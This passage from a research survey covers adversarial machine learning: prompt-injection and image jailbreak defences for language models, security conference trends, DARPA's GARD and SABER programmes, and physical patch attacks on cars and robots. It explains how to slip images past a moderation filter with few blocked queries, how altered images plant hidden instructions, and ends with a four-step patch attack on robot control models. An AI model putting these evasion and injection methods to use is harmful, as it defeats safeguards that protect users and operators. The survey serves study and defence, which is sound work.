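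Schwinn and colleagues blame the many flawed defences for image classifiers on researchers who chased better scores without rigorous, standard evaluations. They argue that language-model research risks repeating the mistake with worse consequences, and they call for simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. Rando and colleagues also want papers to state whether they study a real security problem or a scientific one, and they want the scientific work to use narrow, formal problems.

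Research on images supports the warning but also shows the limits of the advice. Defending against small changes to images is the kind of simple, measurable problem that both groups recommend, yet it remains largely unsolved, and the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on a quarter of test images. Having a clear problem helped researchers identify which defences had failed, but not find one that worked. But "not making any progress" is too strong for prompt injection, which also has a clear goal. SecPO reduced the success of adaptive attacks about sevenfold compared with Meta-SecAlign.

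### Images as inputs to language models

Vision-language models accept images in prompts, so attackers can again use gradients to adjust pixel values gradually, which they can't do with discrete text. Besides causing a wrong label, an altered image may make the model ignore its safety training or follow hidden instructions. This old weakness of image classifiers is now a security problem for chatbots and for agents that read web pages or screens.

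Researchers have also returned to older defences. They adversarially train the CLIP encoders that many vision-language models use to read images, and they use randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a model's answers to noisy copies of an input. They can add Gaussian noise to the image even if the rest of the prompt is text, and they can take the vote if they can sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness against recent jailbreaks that use altered images.

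The main obstacle is computing time, because certifying one input usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. If a model takes two seconds per answer, 100,000 copies would take more than two days. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* therefore examines how the certified radius depends on the number of copies. Cohen's formula suggests that far fewer copies can still be useful. With noise of standard deviation σ, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, while 100 copies can certify up to 1.5σ in a little over three minutes.

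Training on text may also protect against some attacks through images. Chen and colleagues trained their model only against injections in text and found that it also resisted adaptive injections hidden in pictures. This is encouraging because smoothing cannot cover every such attack. Its certificates apply to small changes to a particular picture, so they help if someone tampers with a photograph the user already trusts. But someone who posts a picture online for an agent to read can design it from scratch, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out about spammers in 2018.

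## Security conferences and SaTML

Security researchers also study attacks on machine learning, and they publish much of this work at their own conferences. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which is devoted to the subject, first met in February 2023. A quarter of its papers that year were about the robustness of image models. On the first day of the 2026 meeting, papers on language models outnumbered those on image robustness two to one. Image researchers do not seem to have moved to the general security conferences in large numbers. At NDSS, one of the four leading security conferences, only five of the 265 papers accepted for 2026 were about fooling or protecting image models.

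### Attackers with goals and costs

Security papers usually start from an attacker with a goal, such as getting a scam past a filter, and with limited money and access to the system, whereas image-robustness papers at machine-learning conferences often start from a dataset and a perturbation budget. In its 2027 call for papers, the NDSS Symposium asks for practical work, with a focus on how systems are designed and built. Security researchers often test products already in use, and conferences normally expect them to report any flaw to the product's maker before publishing, so that the maker has time to fix it.

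A study of fraud detection on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, presented at SaTML in 2026, tested an attack that works through real transactions. Some fraud detectors use graph neural networks, which classify accounts partly by their connections to other accounts. Earlier attacks directly changed the numbers describing an account, much as an image attack changes pixel values. But the detector computes those numbers from transactions, so a real fraudster can change them only by making valid transactions, which cost money. The researchers used gradients to find promising changes, then searched for real transactions that would produce them. According to SaTML's *Program*, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against one type of network and needed only two or three transactions. Another type resisted 85.2% of attacks. A perturbation budget alone would not have shown what the attack costs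 or whether a fraudster could carry it out.

### What real attackers do

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, published at the first SaTML, Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They presented three case studies from practice and reviewed recent papers on adversarial machine learning from the leading security conferences. They concluded that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In one case study, phishing pages got past a commercial detector that examines how a page looks. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo, which require no knowledge of the detector's gradients.

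Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2018, mostly by reasoning about what a sensible attacker would do, and Apruzzese and colleagues added examples of real attacks. Three cases can't show how common each tactic is, and companies may never notice the most skilful attacks. Attackers could also turn to gradients if the simple tricks stopped working. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted research on the subject to continue, but with threat models that state the attacker's costs, closer work with industry, and results that others can reproduce.

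In a later study, 20 Canadian chief information security officers described their worries about generative AI. They rated three threats as both likely and harmful: data leaks through everyday use of AI assistants, prompts that steer an assistant beyond its intended use, and fraud using faked voices. They were asked about generative AI, so we can't tell from their answers how they would rank attacks on image classifiers, but the answers help explain why security researchers found so much to study in language models.

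### Counting the queries that get an attacker caught

Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr also considered the burden on the attacker in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, a paper on black-box attacks published at SaTML in 2024. They studied attackers who can submit an image and see only whether a filter accepts or blocks it. Researchers had usually judged such attacks by the total number of queries. But a website may suspend an account that keeps submitting forbidden pictures, while accepted pictures attract no attention, so Debenedetti and colleagues counted blocked queries separately.

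This changes which attack is best. Suppose an attacker has one image that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and wants to find where the filter's decision changes on the line between them. Binary search tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the images, but the filter blocks about five of them.

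The attacker could instead start at the accepted image and move towards the blocked one in 1,024 equal steps, stopping at the first refusal. That takes about 512 queries on average, only one of which is blocked. A compromise is to take up to 32 large steps, then return to the last accepted point and take up to 32 small ones. This needs about 33 queries on average, with two refusals. If an accepted query costs a and a blocked one costs b, the average costs are

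binary search: 5a + 5b  
search in two stages: 31a + 2b

The two-stage search is better once b is more than about nine times a. If a refusal counts for no more than an accepted query, binary search is much better.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing attacks made many queries that were blocked, which would probably make them useless against a filter that suspends accounts. They redesigned the attacks and reduced the number of blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although the total number of queries often rose sharply. An attack that looks efficient in an ordinary benchmark may therefore have too many queries blocked to be practical. Counting blocked queries does not show that a filter is safe, however, since an attacker with many accounts can have more queries blocked before losing access.

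### SaTML's four meetings

In May 2022, Papernot (2022) invited papers for the first SaTML meeting, the *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The conference aimed to understand the weaknesses of machine-learning systems, explore their robustness, and bring researchers into one "unified, coherent scientific community". Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel chaired the programme committee. The invitation came six months before ChatGPT's release, so SaTML did not begin as a response to it.

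SaTML met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2023, in Toronto in 2024, in Copenhagen in 2025 and in Munich in 2026. It published 40 papers in its first year and 34 in its second. The 2025 proceedings were longer, at 1,026 pages according to *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)*, which would be roughly 47 to 58 papers at the average paper lengths of the first two years. Posters for accepted submissions in 2026 were numbered up to 123. If each number stood for a paper, the conference had more than tripled in size since 2024, but the numbering may have had gaps.

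The table sorts the papers by main subject. For 2023 and 2024, it uses the titles listed in *SaTML 2023*, from the computer-science index dblp, and the IEEE Computer Society's *2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* (2024). For 2026, it uses the titles and summaries of the 21 papers presented on the first of the three days. The vision group covers attacks on image models, defences and proofs of robustness, work on shifted or unfamiliar images, and papers on adversarial examples that mention no other kind of data. The language group also includes one 2023 paper on generating sentences and the 2026 study of security officers. The privacy group covers leaks of training data and ways to train or run models without revealing data.

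| Year | Papers counted | Vision robustness | Language models | Privacy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 1 (3%) | 11 (28%) | 18 (45%) |
| 2024 | 34 | 5 (15%) | 3 (9%) | 11 (32%) | 15 (44%) |
| 2026, first day | 21 | 3 (14%) | 6 (29%) | 2 (10%) | 10 (48%) |

The growth in language-model papers is too large to be explained by how the papers were sorted. The fall in vision's share is less certain. If vision still made up a quarter of papers, a random selection of 21 would contain three or fewer vision papers about one time in five. The first day's papers were also not a random selection, because organisers group talks by subject. The day's low count of privacy papers is probably misleading, since *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists another 2026 paper on privacy that was not presented that day, along with one on tampering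 with face-recognition systems.

Privacy was a larger subject than image robustness from the start. The "other" group is also large because SaTML covers fairness, auditing and data poisoning. Six of the 15 papers in that group in 2024 were about poisoning or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. SaTML was therefore never mainly a venue for research on adversarial images, even though several of its regular contributors had become known for that work.

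Work on language models sometimes overlaps with these older subjects. Imperial College London reported that the conference's 2025 best paper award went to a study of membership inference on language models, the task of working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In 2026 the conference ran two contests in which teams attacked or defended systems, one on AI agents and one on databases designed to protect privacy.

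### Image methods in the 2026 programme

The three vision papers from the first day in Munich continued earlier lines of research:

- Somrita Ghosh, Yuelin Xu and Xiao Zhang reduced the cost of adversarial training with extra images. They grouped the images by their internal features and kept a small set, with many near the boundaries between classes. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same with five to ten times fewer extra images, and the whole process took about a quarter of the time.
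- Shaurya Bhatnagar and colleagues built a detector for unfamiliar classes that closely resemble known ones, such as a new species of bird. It separates the overall shape, which many species share, from details such as the beak and tail. It outperformed well-known detectors on birds, dogs and aircraft.
- Mohammadreza Maleki and colleagues combined several conservative verifiers, so that one can certify an image that another misses. Their method tries the fastest verifier first and stops as soon as any of them succeeds. It certified at least as many images as the verifiers it was compared with, and ran up to about 90% faster.

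All three papers made an existing approach more efficient or more precise. None proposed a new defence against adversarial images, which is consistent with a field whose main methods have settled.

Ideas behind image defences also moved to language models. Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal helped create PatchCleanser, which protects image classifiers from a sticker of limited size. With colleagues, they then developed RobustRAG for language models that answer questions using documents found by a search. An attacker may have planted false documents among the results. RobustRAG divides the documents into separate groups, gets an answer from each, and combines the answers so that a few bad groups can't control the result.

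For some questions, RobustRAG guarantees a minimum answer quality against any attacker who plants no more than a set number of documents. A limit on planted documents may be easier to justify than one on pixel changes, since a search service can control where its documents come from. But the guarantee fails if the attacker plants more documents than the defender assumed.

### Whether vision research moved to NDSS

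SaTML is small, but few researchers who left machine-learning conferences seem to have gone to larger security conferences instead, judging by the titles of the 265 papers accepted at NDSS (NDSS Symposium, 2026). Five of the papers were about fooling or protecting models that interpret images, and about 32 were about attacking, protecting or studying language models. The 32 don't include papers that only use a language model as a tool, for example to find bugs in software.

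| NDSS 2026 | Papers | Share of all accepted papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and camera models | 5 | 1.9 |
| Language models | 32 | 12.1 |
| Everything else | 228 | 86.0 |

Three of the five vision papers studied physical attacks on camera-based target-tracking systems, systems exposed to near-infrared light, and thermal cameras. The other two were closer to traditional research on image classifiers. One described a way to detect adversarial examples sent to commercial services, and the other described a method for training more robust models.

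Without a similar count for earlier years, these numbers don't show whether vision papers at NDSS have become more or less common. But they are too small to explain a decline elsewhere. If all four leading security conferences accepted five vision papers a year, the total would be 20, fewer than the 22 papers on image classifiers that the Waseda University list had in August 2026 alone.

Submissions to NDSS rose from 694 for the 2024 meeting to 1,311 for the 2025 one, and security of machine learning, AI and language models became the largest topic, according to NDSS Symposium's *NDSS’25 Insights* (2025). Part of the rise was probably unrelated to AI. Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the programme, noted that Chinese rankings had promoted NDSS to their top tier that year, which seems to have attracted many more submissions from China. NDSS accepted 211 papers in 2025 and 265 in 2026. A rise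 in machine-learning papers at such a conference could therefore reflect its general growth, and would not show that image researchers had moved there.

Smaller meetings have also turned to newer systems. AISec, a workshop on AI and security held alongside the CCS security conference, had a keynote on securing AI agents at its 18th meeting (AISec, *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2025). The adversarial workshop at CVPR changed its theme in a similar way.

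### Whether security reviewers catch weak defences

Reviewers at security conferences can fail to catch a defence that only appears to work, even though these conferences insist on a clear account of the attacker. One example is Sabre, which Alec Diallo and Paul Patras published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Sabre filters suspicious patterns out of an image and reconstructs the image before classifying it.

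Carlini examined the code and found signs of gradient masking. The cause was an error in the code used to test the defence. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre is probably the defence Carlini used as an example in the talk to alignment researchers.

Diallo and Patras responded by changing the defence and adding a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found an error in that version too, and changing one more line reduced its robust accuracy to below the baseline's. After Carlini published these results, Diallo and Patras changed the defence again. Carlini then disabled one line of code during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

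Each repair produced a new defence that the original reviewers had not assessed, so their approval was not evidence for it. The inventors were still entitled to make repairs, and a later version could in principle work. The attacks took very little effort once someone had the code, and a reviewer who ran standard checks for gradient masking would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

One failure does not show that security reviewers miss such errors as often as other reviewers, let alone more often. Machine-learning conferences had accepted all 13 of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, and nobody has tested defences from security conferences in a comparable way. A fair comparison would draw defences at random from both kinds of venue and attack them with equal effort.

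Security reviewers have some procedures that could help. SaTML can ask for a major revision before accepting a paper, and its 2026 timetable set aside two weeks for discussion and revision. At NDSS in 2025, 87.3% of the papers sent back for major revision were eventually accepted (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS’25 Statistics*). The conference accepted only 16% of all submissions, but that rate doesn't show whether anyone ran the code. Its 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, about 22 each, and Pöpper warned that the growing load could make it harder to separate new contributions from minor ones.

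## Government funding: DARPA's GARD programme and what followed

From 2019 to 2024, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid universities and companies to protect machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them. The programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), tested every team's defences on still images. DARPA has since changed what it pays for. Under a 2025 programme, SABER, it hires companies to attack the AI systems of military vehicles and drones. A university programme from 2026 focuses on poisoned training data, AI agents and generative models.

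### What DARPA asked for in 2019

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 with *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. Some press reports date it much later. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) puts the announcement in January 2022, and The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to 'Trick'* describes the programme as new when it was about to end. The mistake probably began in December 2021, when DARPA released software developed under GARD. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* described GARD itself as a "newly available set of tools".

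DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, had three aims: a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. DARPA thought researchers were becoming pessimistic because attacks were improving faster than defences. It considered adversarial training promising but slow, and noted that the method protects only against changes measured in one chosen way. It therefore refused to fund work on defences against specific attacks.

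Teams had to defend still images and either sound or video, using image collections on the scale of ImageNet. At least one test in each phase had to involve a physical-world attack, such as stickers on a street sign. DARPA excluded attacks on privacy, military datasets and general robustness to noise, which left little room for research on distribution shift.

DARPA also required GARD's teams to use published attacks rather than develop new ones for their research. This probably made the tests easier to pass, because a published attack often misses the weak point of a new defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown the year before how much more an attack can achieve when its designers know the defence. DARPA also planned to introduce black-box attacks only in the second phase and white-box attacks only in the third, whereas academic researchers usually start with white-box attacks.

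### How GARD scored a defence

DARPA's two main scores combine four measurements of a system's accuracy:

- N is its accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as Mądry's adversarial training.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The scores are

share recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

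improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

If the share recovered is 1, the defence restores all the accuracy lost to the attack. If the improvement is 2, it restores twice as much accuracy as the existing defence.

In Mądry's CIFAR-10 results, for example, an ordinary network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and about 0% under attack, and adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%. A new defence with 70% accuracy under attack would recover 74% of the accuracy lost to the attack, 1.5 times as much as Mądry's.

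DARPA set these minimum targets, with the share recovered first and the improvement second:

| Phase | Length | Main addition | Images | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | A single sensor | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.3 and 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several cameras or microphones | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor, adaptive defences | 0.95 and 3 | 0.95 and 100 |

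In the CIFAR-10 example, the final target, an improvement of 3, would require 137% accuracy, which is impossible. A team could reach that target only on tests where the existing defence restored less than a third of the lost accuracy. For the sound and video targets, the existing defence would have to restore less than 1%.

In academic results from 2024, the year GARD ended, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.3% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model had about 99.5% on clean images. If the attack reduces the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, the robust model recovers 0.76 of the lost accuracy. The same calculation for ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, gives 0.68. Both figures are close to GARD's second-phase target but far below 0.95, and they cover only small digital changes, not physical attacks.

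A high score would not have proved that a defence was strong, because both scores depend on the attack used and gradient masking can inflate them.

### Teams and money

The University of Maryland received $3.1 million for a four-year project led by Tom Goldstein, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. The team planned to build defences against altered inputs and poisoned training data, and to prove that certain attacks could not get past them. It also wanted to study systems whose security had received little attention, such as copyright detectors and stock-trading bots.

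The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago received almost the same amount. HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020003*, an entry in a database of government awards, lists initial funding of $174,000 in December 2019 and a final total of $3,088,765. The original agreement covered only 12 months, but the work ran until February 2024, so most of the increase probably paid for GARD's later phases rather than an expansion of the project. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead another team, with Georgia Tech, for four years.

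GARD's total yearly cost is harder to establish. The programme has no line in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which covers applied research on information technology, probably because DARPA classed it as basic research. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The Maryland and Toyota awards averaged about $750,000 a year each, so $10 million would have paid for about 13 such teams. Spending may have been higher before the programme began to wind down.

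DARPA also supported work on distribution shift and verification through a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, which aimed to guarantee the safety of autonomous machines that use machine learning. The 2019 budget document lists $15.7 million for it in fiscal 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. Plans for 2020 included monitors to detect when a machine's surroundings began to differ from its training data. The programme also covered control systems and simulation, so only part of this money can have gone to research on images.

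### The tools GARD left behind

GARD's most visible products were public tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) released four sets of material from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google:

- Armory is a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence in standard scenarios, so that other researchers can repeat the test.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a Python library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, which paid for improvements, and Armory relies heavily on it.
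- APRICOT is a set of images for testing printed patches against object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture.
- Google's self-study material, the source of the exercises in AutoAdvExBench, contains defences with known flaws for researchers to practise breaking.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, wanted researchers to test defences as openly as cryptographers test codes. The self-study material also partly made up for the weakness in GARD's rules, because it taught researchers to look for faults in a particular defence instead of relying on standard attacks.

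Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for two patch attacks on an object detector, each with 100 test cases. The figures are the percentages of attacks that achieved the attacker's chosen result. Masked PGD is the usual gradient attack confined to the patch.

| Attack | Patch size | No defence | Baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | All | 99 | 99 |
| Robust DPatch | All | 56 | 61 |
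| Robust DPatch | Small | 51 | 60 |
| Robust DPatch | Medium | 61 | 65 |
| Robust DPatch | Large | 55 | 63 |

The baseline defence gave no useful protection in these tests. It made no difference to the stronger attack, and the weaker attack succeeded five points more often with the defence on. With only 100 cases, chance could easily produce a gap that size, so the results do not show that the defence made the detector more vulnerable.

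The official account of GARD was much more positive. DefenseScoop quotes Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. DARPA had also passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI.

Armory's results do not contradict Turek, because a baseline is a point of comparison, not the best defence GARD produced. Even the best available defence can also fail often. But Turek gave no figures, and *GARD*, DARPA's summary of the programme, lists the public tools without any scores against the 2019 targets. There is therefore better evidence that GARD improved testing than that it produced strong defences.

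### SABER takes the attacks into the field

DARPA invited proposals for its next programme in March 2025, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. SABER funds a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team will try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination in one exercise, and to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes in the other. The programme covers discriminative models, which interpret data from cameras and other sensors, not generative ones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also excludes language models and other foundation models.

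DARPA started SABER because it doubted that attacks developed in the laboratory would work as well on a battlefield. Laboratory researchers usually have full control of the image and often have the model's weights. In the field, the camera and its target may both be moving, the light and weather change, and an attacker must find a way to reach the system. A printed patch may be at the wrong angle to the camera or disappear in sun glare. DARPA therefore regards laboratory results as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks remained "largely unknown".

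Gilmer and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2018, and SABER can test them on real machines. Besides using patches, the red team may poison the data used to retrain a model, break into computers to steal or change the model's weights, or disturb the sensors with radio or other signals. But the attack has to work through the AI, for example by changing the model so that it steers badly rather than by hacking the steering directly. Comparing these methods could show whether adversarial images are a practical threat or whether an attacker would do better with ordinary hacking.

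DARPA measures the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ set how much each one counts. The first experiment in each exercise uses existing tools and provides a baseline. Later experiments should raise effectiveness by 10%, 20% and finally 40%.

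The weights make a large difference. If all are one third, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed, with T at 0.8 and C at 0.5, has an effectiveness of 1.67. If the team prepares the same attack faster and reduces T to 0.2, effectiveness rises 50% to 2.5, with no further loss of speed. With these weights, an attack that took no time, cost nothing and had no effect would score 3, more than either. DARPA left the weights open so that it could adjust them to each exercise, and a much larger weight on performance would avoid this problem.

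SABER does not fund defences. DARPA told bidders that making the target systems more robust was outside the programme's scope, although the red team would share its findings with those systems' operators. This is easy to miss in coverage such as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), which has a headline about defence but describes a contract to develop techniques for attacking and assessing AI systems.

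Academic researchers will also find it harder to take part in SABER or learn from its results. GARD's teams had to publish, whereas SABER's need DARPA's approval before publishing anything. Participants in the field exercises need a security clearance. University staff and students who are not US citizens can join only if they are permanent residents or have a similar status, and their universities must keep them away from the classified work.

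### SABER's contracts and progress

DARPA received 51 bids, and three contracts from 2026 are public. HigherGov (2026) lists BAE Systems' contract at up to $3.89 million, and BidPulsar (2026) lists Lockheed Martin's at $4.70 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for $4 million. It will lead work on physical attacks in partnership with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous machines.

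These contracts total about $12.6 million over two years, or $6.3 million a year, compared with the $10 million requested for GARD's last year. This is not enough to conclude that DARPA now spends less on vision systems, because SABER may have other contracts and the government also pays for its own staff and the exercises.

The BAE contract began on 1 February 2026. If the programme started then and kept to DARPA's plan, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026, with further experiments in August and November and a last one in February 2027. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. Outsiders may learn little about how well the red team's attacks worked, even if the team has already finished most of the first exercise.

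### What replaced GARD for universities

University researchers have a closer successor to GARD in AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), makes adversarial robustness one of three subjects, alongside understanding how AI systems work and keeping them under human control. It sets five challenges in robustness:

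- training models that resist poisoned data, even when nobody can check the whole dataset
- defending systems against AI attackers that probe them repeatedly and learn from the responses
- keeping a group of AI agents working when an attacker has taken over some of them
- protecting models that continue to learn from new data after deployment
- developing tests that officials can rely on when deciding whether to use a system

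None of these challenges is specifically about image classifiers, although a vision project could fit several of them. Some older questions remain in the work on continual learning, which includes distinguishing ordinary distribution shift from data planted by an attacker, and in the new tests, which should measure performance under adaptive attacks.

DARPA's change of subject partly reflects a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who helped to choose the new topic. DARPA also offers universities access to very large models and the computing power to study them. In 2019, by contrast, it asked researchers to start with still images because most existing work on adversarial attacks dealt with them.

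Another US programme, TrojAI, also widened its scope. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started it in 2019 to find backdoors hidden in trained models. The first tests used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

Ordinary research grants have kept academic studies of image models going, including National Science Foundation funding for OpenOOD and German research ministry funding for VanillaBench. But these grants do not replace GARD's combination of several teams, shared tests and a common set of targets for defences.

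## Cars, medical imaging and other deployed uses

Carmakers, hospitals and aircraft manufacturers use image models for narrow jobs, such as reading speed-limit signs or outlining a kidney on a scan. The job stays the same for years, the maker usually knows which cameras or scanners will supply the pictures, and a mistake can injure someone. Regulators also want evidence that the system works. These conditions have kept research on image robustness going, but they have changed what researchers need to measure, because a mislabelled picture matters only if the car, robot or hospital then does something harmful. Attacks that worked well on academic models often failed on commercial cars. The problems hospitals have documented were mostly caused by new equipment and different patients rather than by attackers.

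### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial image classifier, a car's sign-recognition system. The researchers, who could not see inside the model, printed speed-limit signs altered with patterns that people would be less likely to notice. The signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

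Most later studies attacked models that researchers had trained themselves, so it was unclear how many cars on the road were vulnerable. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, researchers presented the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against specific functions of certain systems but did not work on other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than expected from results on academic models.

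One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember where they have seen a sign. Once the car recognises a stop sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed that spot. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of camera frames, each frame is independent of the others, and the car takes 30 frames on its approach. A test that counts frames would give the attack a success rate of 90%. But the car misses the sign only if the attack works in every frame, and the chance of that is

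0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 90%. Memory makes a fake sign more likely to succeed, however. If the car accepts a sign after detecting it in a single frame, a fake that works in only 10% of frames would succeed on 96% of approaches. The usual test therefore overstates the danger of hidden signs and understates the danger of fake ones.

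Other parts of the car can also make up for a missed object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but could still fail to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites an attack that did affect the driving, in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

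Researchers still often test only the detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a single printed patch to fool several object detectors. They adjusted its colours to fool YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN while varying the angle, lighting and crop, then tried it on a third detector, SSD. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds and labels objects.

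| Patch on the object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Best earlier attack | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' patch | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

The white patch shows how much covering part of the object lowers the score on its own. The attack patch lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than the white patch did, although the attackers had not used SSD to design it. These scores come from patches pasted into digital images. Zhu and colleagues show example pictures for printed patches and a driving simulator but give no success rates for either, and they did not test commercial cars.

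The evidence for defences has similar gaps. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a real 35 mph sign with two printed strips covering about 19% of its surface. Ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and classifiers trained with the new method did so in 12. But the 16 cases came from testing four networks at four distances, all with the same sign and the same attack, which was designed against other models. The paper leaves attackers with access to the defended network for future work, even though such attackers have broken many earlier defences.

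*AdROD* (2026) sets a stricter test for a defended driving detector. Its attackers can attach patterns to objects, project light onto them or put something nearby, but cannot change the digital image. The strongest of them knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws while running. These limits are realistic for someone at the roadside, and the test still follows the rule that a defence should not depend on a secret design.

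A few groups produce much of the work on traffic signs. Pedram MohajerAnsari, Amir Salarpour and Mert Pesé developed the defence tested on the 35 mph sign and co-wrote both papers on traffic-sign shadows in CVF's proceedings of the 2026 CVPR workshop.

### What the automotive standards ask for

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in cars even though nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian against low sun. Carmakers must identify situations that could trigger such errors, change the design or restrict its use, and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. These requirements address what researchers call distribution shift. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

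ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to AI components. It requires safety requirements specific to the AI component, data that cover the conditions in which the car will drive, an analysis of how wrong outputs could cause harm, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. The maker has to combine this evidence into an argument that the car is safe enough. Neither document sets a minimum robust accuracy, and a good leaderboard score would be only a small part of such an argument. The maker would still have to show whether errors in single images lead to dangerous driving.

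### Robots that act on what they see

Robots appear to have become a popular new target. Waseda University keeps a list of papers on the security of physical AI, which goes back to 2013 and sorts them by platform into driving, drones, robotics and embodied AI. Its separate list of adversarial-example papers has five August 2026 titles about robots or the models that control them, three about autonomous vehicles and one about drones, counting only papers that scored at least 60% for similarity to Carlini's original list. These counts cover a single month, which is too short to establish a trend.

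Many of the robot papers attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task. The attacker can use the model's internal information but cannot change the model or command the robot. The attack works as follows:

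1. Record up to 40 frames at the start of the task.
2. Find the small square of the image that gets most of the model's attention as it processes the instruction.
3. Adjust the colours of a patch in that square. The patch should draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and push the arm in a direction that bends its path sharply.
4. Keep the same patch in place for the rest of the task.

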